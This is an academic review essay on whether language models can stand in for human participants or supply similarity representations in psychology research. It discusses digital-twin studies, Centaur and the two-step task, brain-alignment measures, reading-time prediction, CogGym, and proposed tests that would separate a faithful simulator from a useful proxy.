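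Peng and colleagues used digital twins as a demanding test of whether a model can simulate individuals. They started with a public dataset in which Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 was then given all of each person's earlier answers and asked to respond to the new questions as that person would. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

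The researchers measured accuracy as:

accuracy = 1 − (gap between the person's answer and the twin's ÷ range of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The study also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome, which shows whether the twins' answers predict who will answer high and who will answer low.

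| What GPT-4.1 received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| *Random answers, no model* | *0.629* | *0.001* |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only 0.119 above the score for random answers, 0.629. The highest achievable accuracy is also below 1, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Figures from an earlier study with the same dataset imply that people's agreement with their own previous answers was about 0.82. Most of the twins' lead over random answers came from GPT-4.1's general expectations about people. The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that could have been due to chance.

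Full profiles improved the correlation more than the accuracy. Suppose two people with the same background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulated twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point off, but the full profiles put the two people in the right order. On this question, full profiles raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Detailed information about a person can therefore help when it bears closely on the question.

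### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues call the first distortion insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no profile than to those of the people the twins represented. The researchers also found stereotyping, since twins given full profiles answered much like twins given only demographic facts.

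The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. The twins' answers also had ideological biases. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, they showed more trust in others, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.

The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is added to the choices. GPT-4.1 had each person's results on a series of cognitive tests but still answered better than the person would.

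The low variation isn't necessarily a mistake, though. When a forecaster has little information about someone, her best guess is close to the average. If twins' answers correlate with people's at 0.2, the most accurate twins would have only a fifth of the human standard deviation. Take the average squared error from giving everyone the average answer as 1. The most accurate twins would then have an error of 0.96, and twins with a fully human spread would have an error of:

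1 + 1 − (2 × 0.2) = 1.6

If the twins' answers varied as much as real people's, they would thus predict individuals less accurately than a single average answer for everybody, unless the correlation rose above 0.5. A researcher therefore has to choose between the best guess about each person and a realistic spread of answers. With so weak a correlation she can't have both, so it would be unfair to criticise the same twins both for being inaccurate and for giving answers that vary too little.

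Simulated responses can also vary too little within groups and too much between them. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A model would make both errors if it gave every member of a group that group's most common answer. If 60% of one group and 40% of another supported a policy, simulated support would be 100% and 0%.

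### When more information helps

A later version of the twins study tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, although Peng and colleagues say their prompt formatting may have been partly to blame. A summary about a tenth as long as the full profile worked nearly as well, so profile length doesn't seem to be the main limitation.

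Another study, which Peng and colleagues summarise, built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported much better results. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again. Interviews may well reveal things that questionnaires miss. But the data are not public, so Peng and colleagues couldn't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

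The interview study's higher correlations also measure something different, namely how closely a twin's answers track one person's answers across questions. Nearly everyone would rate a holiday above a dental operation, so a twin that always gave the average person's answer would do well on this measure without predicting who likes holidays most.

The content of the profile matters too. In a study by Lu and colleagues, participants who valued openness to change suggested activities that judges found more novel and more fun. GPT-4o was given each participant's values and thinking style but didn't reproduce this pattern. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict where people would click first on websites and apps in twelve real studies with 3,431 participants. Its clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks, and neither more detailed personas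 nor a newer model, GPT-5.2, helped much. The researchers work with a company that runs a platform for testing designs on real users, so independent replication would be valuable.

Special training may work better than longer descriptions. Chiron, which learned to reproduce differences between people, predicted individuals' withheld answers better than frontier models did. But reproducing variety well doesn't necessarily mean the rest of the simulation is sound. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that how lifelike simulated answers were correlated only weakly with how accurately they showed the effect of an experimental treatment. Choosing the model or prompt with the most lifelike answers sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate.

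The same pattern appeared in two further experiments that covered 12 and 27 countries and 20,785 people. The mismatch was larger for people's behaviour than for their attitudes, and the models seemed to infer behaviour from attitudes. A model that has learned that people who worry about the climate approve of recycling may overestimate how many of them recycle.

### Consequences for a simulated participant

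Contamination makes a simulated participant look more reliable than it is. A researcher might test a model on twenty published experiments, find close agreement, and then use the model in place of volunteers in a new experiment. Hullman and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't justify the substitution if the training data included the published experiments but nothing like the new one. The twins' success with the classic default experiment would have been a poor guide to their performance on the new version.

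Missing sensory knowledge is a more limited problem. A simulated participant may be adequate for questions about fairness but poor for questions about flavour, and a researcher can use it only where it is adequate. Averaging is less of a problem for researchers who want only the typical answer than for those who need to predict what each person will do. But even the twins' mean answers differed from people's by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes them about as accurate as the mean of ten volunteers, and recruiting ten volunteers would not be expensive.

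### Consequences for a representational proxy

Contamination can matter even if a proxy doesn't recall an experiment's result. A psychologist who wants a model's ratings of new words will usually validate it on words that people have already rated. If those ratings were in its training data, the model could do well on the validation words and still do badly on the new ones. Pictures carry the same risk. *GenPT* (2026) reports strong evidence that models had been trained on the pictures from classic projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous scenes. A model's map of those pictures might reflect what textbooks say about them more than how they look, much as GPT-4o's map of the rocks might reflect their geological types.

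Gaps in a language model's sensory knowledge carry over into any theory that uses its similarity ratings. Suppose a psychologist wants to predict which herbal teas people will confuse by taste. If the training text mostly describes both mint and chamomile as soothing bedtime drinks, the language model may rate them as very similar. The GCM would then predict that people often mistake one for the other. When they don't, she may blame the GCM, although the error came from the similarity ratings. Using several language models helps less with this problem than with the quirks of a single model, because they all learned from much the same text and may share the gap. A small set of similarity ratings from people who have tasted both teas would reveal the gap.

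When a model stands in for people, averaging is often harmless and can even help. In Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, people and simulated participants rated the similarity of pairs drawn from 67 words. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's averages at 0.70, compared with 0.46 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4's simulated participants were too alike, and no model reproduced both the typical level of agreement between two people and its range. The simulated participants differed only in title and surname, such as "Ms. Kim" or "Dr. Olson", which gave the model almost no information about how each would judge similarity. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 is a good source of average similarity judgments, but it doesn't rule out that fuller profiles could produce individual ones.

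Whether an average map is good enough depends on what the theory has to predict. In a hypothetical group, half the people classify rocks only by colour and half only by grain. A new rock has the same colour as the remembered example of category A and the same grain as the remembered example of category B. For people who use colour, the rock is at distance 0 from A and 2 from B. With both of its main parameters set to 1, the GCM predicts that they answer A with a probability of 0.88. For people who use grain, the probability is 0.12, so the group as a whole answers A half the time.

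An average map would put the new rock equally far from both examples, so the GCM would also predict 0.50. That prediction matches the group exactly but is badly wrong for every person in it. The researcher can correct this by giving each person their own weights for colour and grain, but only if the map has a separate axis for each feature.

The rock study can't show how serious this is in practice, because it predicted proportions pooled across many learners. Ogg and Wolmetz compared individuals, but they didn't use the ratings in a theory of behaviour. The problem may be serious, because in Simkova and colleagues' study, people's arrangements of photographs and captions matched much better when averaged than between individuals.

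Agreement is harder to expect across cultures, because a model's training text overrepresents people who write a lot and whose languages it covers well. The twins' greater accuracy for richer and better-educated Americans may be a mild version of the same problem. Imschloss and colleagues describe a study by Motoki and colleagues that tested GPT's associations between tastes, colours and shapes in three languages. GPT generally reproduced people's associations, with some differences between languages and between versions of the model. This is encouraging, but the study didn't test whether a map built from such associations, like sweet with pink and round, would predict behaviour. A psychologist who used GPT-4o's map for learners in another country would be assuming that those learners see the same similarities, and would need some ratings from them to check.

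## Whether similar answers come from similar processes

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* distinguishes functional from structural likeness. Two systems are functionally alike if they give the same outputs, and structurally alike if they have the same internal organisation and limits. A child and a pocket calculator both answer 56 to 7 × 8, but the child probably remembers it from a times table, while the calculator works it out in binary. They also have different limits, since the child might answer 54 when tired and the calculator doesn't get tired.

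Structural likeness is a matter of degree. The LAPITHS study repeats a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Researchers don't need that much likeness, so they have to decide which similarities matter. The study compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without working like birds. Birds and planes do share some processes, since their wings produce lift in much the same way, but only birds flap. A biologist could therefore learn something about gliding from an aeroplane, but very little about take-off. Similarly, psychologists can ask whether Centaur shares the processes that a theory proposes for a particular task.

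### Two ways to choose a rocket

The two-step task suits this question because two ways of learning lead to different choices in it. In the usual version, a player searches for treasure on two planets. She picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. When she lands, she picks one of two aliens, who gives her either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so she has to keep learning.

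A model-free learner repeats choices that were rewarded. A model-based learner also considers where the rockets usually go. "Model" here means the player's own picture of the game, not a language model. Suppose the left rocket usually flies to the blue planet, but this time it takes the player to the red one, where she finds treasure. A model-free learner will tend to pick the left rocket again, while a model-based learner will tend to pick the right one, because it usually flies to the red planet.

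| Last trip | Result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet | Treasure | Same rocket | Same rocket |
| Usual planet | Junk | Other rocket | Other rocket |
| Unusual planet | Treasure | Same rocket | Other rocket |
| Unusual planet | Junk | Other rocket | Same rocket |

Many people seem to do some of each. To estimate a player's mix, researchers fit a theory in which every rocket has two values:

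value of a rocket = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

A rocket's model-free value depends on how much reward has followed from choosing it, while its model-based value depends on the aliens at each destination. If the player rates the best alien on the blue planet at 0.4 and the best on the red planet at 0.8, the left rocket's model-based value is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the right rocket's is 0.68. Suppose their model-free values are 0.6 and 0.5, because the left rocket has by chance led to more reward. A player with w = 0.2 then values the left rocket more (0.58 to 0.54), while a player with w = 0.8 values the right one more (0.64 to 0.54). The researcher estimates w together with a few other numbers, such as how fast the player learns and how much she tends to repeat her choices, by finding the values that make her actual choices most probable.

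Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game by itself and estimated the mix of model-free and model-based learning in each run. Some runs were purely one or the other and some were in between, and the distribution had two peaks, as it did for people. Centaur therefore reproduced a spread of strategies, which is harder than reproducing an average.

But Psych-101 includes the spaceship version of the task, so Centaur had trained on sessions from many kinds of player. If a simulated session started in a model-free style, Centaur might continue in that style because real players tend to be consistent, without calculating any rocket's value. It might instead have learned to calculate something like the two values, and the distribution of w would look the same.

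People may not even combine two processes. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that people make mostly model-based choices when they get better instructions, and that a model-based player who misunderstands the game can appear to combine both processes. If they are right, the variation among people that Centaur reproduced may partly reflect different misunderstandings of the rules.

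### A score for structure

The LAPITHS study tries to measure structural likeness by giving Centaur a 1 or a 0 on each of four requirements taken from theories of how people do the two-step task.

| Requirement | Weight | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|
| Learns step by step from feedback | 1/3 | 0 |
| Calculates a rocket's value from where it goes | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeps earlier events available | 1/6 | 1 |
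| Has a limited memory | 1/6 | 0 |

Centaur's structural score is therefore 0.17. It also gets 0.37 for generality, because it handles language, numbers and reasoning but not vision or movement, and 0.96 for matching human performance. The overall score counts structure as half:

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

Raising or lowering the weights by 30% moves the result between 0.32 and 0.51.

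The zero for limited memory is justified, because Centaur has access to every earlier trial in its prompt, while people can keep only about three or four items in mind. The first two zeros affect the total more and have less support. The study gives Centaur a zero for learning from feedback because its weights stay fixed during the game. But the standard theory of the task also has fixed settings, such as a learning rate, and only its estimates of value change. Centaur could hold such estimates in its internal activity, which changes with every new line of text. The study also gives Centaur a zero for explicitly representing where the rockets go, without having looked for such a representation inside the model.

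The performance score oddly penalizes Centaur for predicting people better than a reinforcement-learning theory did. The two-step task has no right answer to compare with, so the study uses the theory's prediction score, 0.58, as its human baseline. Centaur scored 0.51, where lower is better and an even guess scores 0.69. A model that predicted every choice perfectly would get only 1 ÷ (1 + 0.58) = 0.63 for accuracy, compared with Centaur's 0.93. Since the study does not score any other model, it is hard to say whether 0.42 is low.

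The study's argument about response times is stronger. Centaur's uncertainty predicted how long people took to respond, which Binz and colleagues had counted in its favour. But that uncertainty comes from the probabilities Centaur gives to the choices, so any model with accurate probabilities would also predict response times, however it arrived at those probabilities.

### Can ordinary models do the same?

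The LAPITHS study also tries to show that ordinary language models can match people on the two-step task without Centaur's training. It gave five of them a file describing the game's rewards and compared their answers with 300 human decisions. Llama 4 Maverick's near tie with Centaur came from this test, where they scored about 0.54 and 0.51 respectively (lower is better). All five models beat the published score of 0.61 for a cognitive model.

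However, the file listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial. Players learn this only after they choose, and Centaur did not have it either. In a control, the researchers removed this information for two of the models:

| Model | With the current payoffs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.688 |

Giving both options equal probability scores 0.693, so without the payoffs GPT-5.1 barely beat chance. People who have learned which aliens are generous will often choose one that gives a reward, so a model given the payoffs can predict many of their choices by picking a rewarding alien. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary models can predict people as well as Centaur does from the same information.

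The study's general argument, that good predictions don't establish a human-like process, holds without this experiment. But apart from memory, the study does not establish that Centaur's process differs from a person's.

### What a match with the brain means

Brain scans might seem to give more direct evidence about process. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They ran the text of the sessions through Centaur and recorded its internal activity. For each region of each person's brain, they fitted a weighted combination of that activity to two blocks of scans and tested it on a third.

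Centaur's activity predicted the brain scans better than the original Llama's did at every layer compared, even though Centaur's training included no brain data. Centaur's correlation with the scans peaked at about 0.37. In a second dataset, in which five people read sentences, the improvement over Llama was only about 0.007 and was not significant at any single layer.

The extra training could have improved these predictions without making Centaur's process more humanlike. Centaur learned to predict people's choices, and brain scans record activity that accompanies a choice, such as preparing to press a particular button. A model that represents the coming choice more accurately should therefore predict some brain activity more accurately, even if it computes the choice differently from people.

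The LAPITHS study tried to show that a match with the brain is easy to achieve. It asked three general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision. The models' numbers correlated with people's at 0.86 to 0.93 on average, far above Centaur's 0.37. But the prompt included sample human values for both steps of the task, and visual regions were much more active than the others in both samples. The two samples correlate at about 0.89, so a model could get a high score by copying one of them every time. The study acknowledges that copying may explain part of the result.

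The two correlations also measure different things. The LAPITHS figure measures whether a model predicts which regions are generally more active. Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur could predict how activity within a region changed from one moment to the next, and copying the same numbers every time would have scored nothing on that test. The LAPITHS result is therefore a good reason to distrust the LAPITHS measure of brain alignment, but little reason to distrust the one used for Centaur.

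Other researchers compare models and brains with representational similarity analysis. They present the same items to both and make a table for each, showing how differently it responds to the two items in every pair. Then they correlate the two tables. This avoids matching individual artificial neurons with individual regions of the brain, but it discards information about what each system is responding to.

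Suppose two systems are shown a cat, a dog, a hammer and a saw. One responds only to fur, and the other only to whether a thing is alive. Each gives one response to the animals and another to the tools. Their tables are therefore identical, and the analysis gives them a perfect score even though they detect different things. A teddy bear would reveal the difference, because it has fur but isn't alive. Different systems can score well when the features they detect occur together in the chosen items, which is likely when the items fall into a few broad categories.

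This is a serious weakness if the aim is to show that a model works as people do, and a lesser one if the model's representations are used as a proxy for people's. But even in the second case, a psychologist who built her map from animals and tools would get poor predictions if she added toys.

### Models that remember too much

Differences in structure should be easiest to see where people reach their limits, and reading is a good test. People read predictable words faster than surprising ones, so psychologists use language models' probabilities to predict how long readers spend on each word. In early studies, models that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this relationship reversed in studies from around 2022 on. They argue that newer models predict text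 much better than people do.

One proposed cause of the mismatch between models and readers is a difference in long-term memory. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model will predict "Tupelo", but many readers have never learned this or have forgotten it. Consistent with this explanation, proper names are much more predictable for models than for readers, and the gap grows with model size.

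The other cause is short-term memory. Every earlier word stays available to a transformer, as all 256 digits did to Centaur in the recall test. When a passage repeats, a model may give the repeated words a probability close to 1, but people don't read them as quickly as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" interferes with their memory of "keys". Transformers make this mistake much less often.

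Oh and Linzen recommend building models with less training data and more human-like memories. They call the existing evidence preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts that do not vary the demands on memory in a controlled way. An experimenter could, for instance, time people as they read about Elvis's birthplace and then ask whether they already knew where he was born.

Some results support their recommendation. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022) found that models' predictions came closer to human reading behaviour when the models were given only the last few words of the text. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) makes a more surprising claim in its title, since an n-gram model only counts short sequences of words. Readers follow plots and arguments over many pages,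 so the model that best predicts their reading times may still be a poor account of how they read.

Giving a model a human limitation can also make its behaviour less human. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small transformers on 10 million or 100 million words. Half of the models kept full access to the last few words, while earlier words gradually faded. Each of these had a counterpart with perfect memory that started from the same settings and received the same text in the same order.

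Fading memory helped the models learn. Their scores on a grammar test rose by 1.0 percentage point with the smaller dataset and 2.3 with the larger one. But the models became worse at predicting reading times, both when people pressed a key to reveal each word and when a camera tracked their eyes. The training data were on a human scale, so superhuman knowledge can't explain the worse predictions.

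The simulated forgetting was crude because it depended only on how far back a word was, whereas people remember some words and quickly forget others. A better imitation might improve both learning and the prediction of reading times. For now, the result shows that structural similarity in one respect doesn't guarantee similar behavior either, so psychologists can't make a model faithful just by adding human limits one at a time.

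### The same verdict for different reasons

Models can also agree with people while starting from different beliefs. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that people had solved well in an earlier study. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that each is the doctor, then estimates again after being told that one of them, say the woman, recently performed surgery. It also estimates what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery.

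Bayes' rule says how these estimates should fit together:

new chance = (old chance × share of doctors) ÷ [(old chance × share of doctors) + (1 − old chance) × share of nurses]

If someone thinks there is a 33% chance that the woman is the doctor, and that 40% of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery, then learning that the woman performs surgery should raise that chance to about 80%. If they think no nurses perform surgery, it should rise to 100%, whatever they thought at first.

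Both models' answers were about as close to Bayes' rule as people's were. But in 99% to 100% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, while people tended to think that some do. The models' estimate may well be more accurate, but it makes the problem much easier. If no nurses perform surgery, whoever performed surgery must be the doctor, and there is no need to weigh any evidence.

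The models did not apply even this rule consistently. When Claude estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, all 210 of its answers about the person who performed surgery were 100%. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%. The order of the questions also affected people's answers, but less.

In another part of the study, people and models judged a scenario in which a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. People rated this statement somewhat negatively for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o rated it lower than people did, and Claude nearly always gave it the lowest rating. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the people and the models had just used the same kind of reasoning in a problem about a pilot and a flight attendant.

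The charge is more justified against people than against the models. If some nurses perform surgery and most doctors are men, the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. But if no nurses perform surgery, both people must be doctors and Person X is wrong. By the models' own estimates, a low rating for accuracy was therefore correct, though this doesn't show that the statement deserved the lowest possible rating for fairness. The models also judged similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers harshly, while people judged them less harshly. A psychologist who tested only the statement about doctors might have concluded that people and models object to it for the same reason.

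GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are well behind current models, which may give more varied estimates. But a higher score on problems like this would not show whether a newer model was weighing the evidence or applying a better rule.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine and alter a language model's internal activity much more freely than a person's. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, did both with small open models from Google and Meta. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate a model's activity into many simpler features. They then grouped features that responded to similar tasks into 270 "parcels", by analogy with the regions on a brain map, and gave each a description, such as analysing contradictions.

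Some of the researchers' evidence is correlational. The descriptions were better than several simpler methods at predicting which new texts would activate a parcel, and similar parcels appeared in different models. The researchers also report that parcel activity helped predict brain activity in people listening to or reading natural language, and that it guided improvements to existing theories of human decision-making.

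Other evidence comes from experiments showing that the parcels contribute to what the model does. When the researchers changed a parcel's activity, the model's output shifted in the direction the parcel's description predicted. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability also lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones did.

That still doesn't mean people have anything similar. A parcel for contradictions might respond to words such as "not" and "never", while a person compares what two statements mean. Suppressing the parcel would harm the model's performance whether it responded to those words or compared meanings. Sun and colleagues say that their comparisons do not imply biological equivalence.

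Binz and colleagues also propose using sparse autoencoders on Centaur. In the two-step task, for example, a researcher might find a feature that is more active when Centaur's choices are model-based. That feature might only indicate that the player has been switching rockets. But if she suppresses it and Centaur's choices no longer depend on where the rockets usually go, while Centaur still repeats choices that were rewarded, then the feature helps to produce model-based play.

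To argue that this process is human-like, she would need to compare the change with one in people. The LAPITHS study cites evidence that people become less model-based and more model-free when something else occupies their working memory. She could weaken Centaur's access to earlier trials and see whether its play shifts in the same way. If its play just became more random, its resemblance to people in the ordinary game probably came from a different process.

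## Tests that would separate a simulator from a source of representations

A faithful simulator and a useful proxy should produce different results in several experiments, such as one that loads people's working memory while weakening Centaur's access to earlier trials. The table lists six, and its last column gives the results that would make a model unsuitable for both purposes.

| Test | A faithful simulator should | A good proxy could, without harm | Would count against both |
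|---|---|---|---|
| New items that reverse the meaning | Change its answers when people do, by about as much | Give the wrong answer, if its ratings still register what changed | Its answers and ratings stay the same although people see a clear difference |
| New task structures | Predict people's choices from unfamiliar instructions | Ignore the instructions, because the theory supplies the task | Its own predictions fail, and so does the theory with its ratings, while the theory with human ratings succeeds |
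| Error patterns | Make people's mistakes on the same items | Make different mistakes, or none | Its choices and its ratings both mix up things that people never confuse |
| Time or memory load | Get worse where people get worse | Show no effect, if the theory has its own account of load | Under load people rely on a feature that is missing from both its choices and its ratings |
| Individual differences | Reproduce how people differ and which answers go together | Supply one average map, if the theory can weight it for each person | Some people rely on a feature that its simulated people and its map both lack |
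| Interventions inside the model | Change as people do when something disrupts the matching process | Use any internal process at all | Its match with people disappears once it can no longer recognise published items |

A simulator has to pass every test that bears on how a researcher plans to use it. A proxy has to meet fewer requirements because it supplies only the representations, and a separate theory uses them to predict behavior. If a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the proxy or in the theory. Running the theory again with human ratings in place of the proxy's representations shows which.

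### Similar choices, different weights

Error patterns are most informative when a theory predicts side effects that nobody would think to imitate. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) uses a theory of how context affects shopping. A shopper tends to see jam as a treat in a farm shop and as a staple in a convenience store. In the farm shop, she should choose the expensive jar more often. She should also react less to a rise in its price and more to an improvement in its quality.

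Twelve models made about 140,000 choices between standard and premium products, with cues that suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often after a treat cue. In the ten models whose sensitivity to price and quality could also be measured, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue shifted in the predicted direction on both. If the direction of each shift had been random, 25% would have done so.

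No volunteers answered these questions, so the result counts against the models only if the theory is right about people. The same study also used GPT-5.4 as a proxy, including its 0-to-100 ratings of every product's quality in the analysis. Those ratings correlated at 0.96 with Claude's, which suggests the two models are consistent with each other but doesn't show that shoppers would agree with either.

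Researchers can also fit the same theories to people and to models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. In the theory that fitted people best, the player considers how her choice will influence the employer's next one. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1 earned far less, at 18.5 points per trial. When the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice first, its average rose to 27.8, level with people's. A strategy that appears only after such a prompt is weak evidence about what the model would do as an ordinary participant.

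People had four seconds for each choice, but the text version had no time limit. To test the effect of time pressure, a researcher could give some volunteers two seconds and others ten, describe each limit to the model, and see whether its strategy changes in the same way as theirs.

Another kind of intervention changes a model's training data. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with quantities chosen to resemble those people meet in life. The model predicted people's choices about gambles and delayed rewards better than many traditional cognitive models did. A model can therefore match people on such tasks without training on text about how they gamble, though larger models may still rely on such text.

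### Agreement across 258 experiments

CogGym, which Wu and colleagues released in 2026, is the broadest recent test of whether models answer as people do. Each of its 258 experiments has a single specification that generates both a web page and a prompt, so volunteers and models get closely matched instructions and response options. The researchers ran each of 50 models ten times per trial and compared average answers.

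Even the best models fell well short of matching people's averages, especially on video, and noise in the human data explains only part of the gap. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new volunteers, the new averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 62% on the same experiments, about three quarters as much.

CogGym also measures the distance between the whole distribution of a model's answers and that of people's answers, with 0 being a perfect match. A model's answers vary too little when it is asked repeatedly, so the researchers had models estimate the distribution instead.

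| Material | Best model | One half of the volunteers against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.25 | 0.07 |

It is implausible that the models differ from people on CogGym because they are better at the tasks. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini matched people better where it was relatively more accurate. But Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments on which people do well, so greater ability may still explain differences on tasks that strain human memory.

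Larger open models matched people better than smaller ones. Once the researchers accounted for size, release date made no detectable difference for text or images. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026. Stronger models have come out since, but they may not match people more closely.

These results count against any of the tested models being a faithful simulator of everyday reasoning in general. A model could still be faithful on particular tasks, because Gemini matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes within a single paper. The results provide little evidence about proxies, since most of the experiments measure a final judgement, which is what a theory would have to explain. CogGym also leaves out response times and any task in which later trials depend on earlier answers, so it lacks much of what the tests of load and learning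 would need.

### One person's way of thinking

An individual's habits of thought should carry over to problems she has never worked on. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the papers of 217 AI researchers. They sorted each researcher's papers by topic and held back the most recent topic. A model then read the earlier papers and wrote the background, motivation, approach and solution that the researcher would give for a problem from the held-back topic. In an easier condition, the model read other papers on the held-back topic.

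Three senior doctoral students judged 100 of the results for each model and condition.

| Model and what it read | Unrelated to the author | Copied earlier research | Tried to transfer the thinking but failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, same topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, same topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

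Gu and colleagues conclude that models can imitate a researcher's behaviour but can't yet absorb the thinking behind it. Their automatic scores suggest that even the imitation is limited. A small OpenAI model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each text matched the meaning of what the author wrote. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 with no history, 3.62 with the author's earlier work and 3.49 with somebody else's. The order was the same for the other three models in the main comparison. Gu and colleagues take the gap between the author's history and a stranger's as a sign that models respond to who the author is. But the author's history didn't improve scores over having none, so the gap may only mean that a stranger's papers distract the models more.

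When the researchers gave one model extra training on all the authors together, its wording came closer to the real papers, but its scores for most aspects of thinking style fell.

The low success rates are hard to interpret without a human comparison. The students agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they judged only the models' texts. If they had also judged the authors' real papers, or a close colleague's imitations, those might not have earned the top grade often either. Co-authors and reviewers also shape a published introduction, so it is an indirect record of how any one person thinks. The study is a reason to distrust a simulation of a particular scholar, but it has little bearing on simulations of a typical volunteer and almost none on a map of how rocks look.

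### Three predictions from one dataset

The most direct way to compare the two uses is to make both predict the same choices. The rock experiment, in which people learned to sort 120 photographs into ten types, would suit this well. A researcher would make three sets of predictions:

- **Direct.** The VLM sees the labelled photographs that learners studied, then a new one, and gives the probability that a learner would choose each of the ten names.
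- **Model map.** The VLM rates the similarity of each pair, and the GCM turns the resulting map into predictions.
- **Human map.** The GCM does the same with a map from volunteers' ratings.

The comparison is only fair if each method has similar freedom to fit the data. The GCM has three adjustable numbers, so the direct predictions should have at least two, one for guessing and one for how strongly they favour the most likely name. The researcher should fit all of these on some photographs and score the predictions on others. Made-up names for the rock types would make it harder for the VLM to answer from its knowledge of geology. The human map needs around 20 ratings per pair, or it may lose only because it is noisy. The researcher should also score separately how well each method predicts learners' wrong answers, because a method can do well overall just by predicting that learners are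 usually right.

| Best to worst | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Direct, model map, human map | The model has information about learners' choices that the GCM cannot get from its ratings. It is the best forecaster and possibly a faithful simulator. |
| Direct, human map, model map | The model forecasts well, but apparently not by means of the similarities it reports. It is a poor proxy. |
| Model map, direct, human map | The ratings are valuable, and the GCM uses them better than the model does. This favours the proxy. |
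| Model map, human map, direct | This is the clearest result for the proxy and against the simulator. |
| Human map, model map, direct | The model's ratings are second best, but useful where nobody has collected human ones. |
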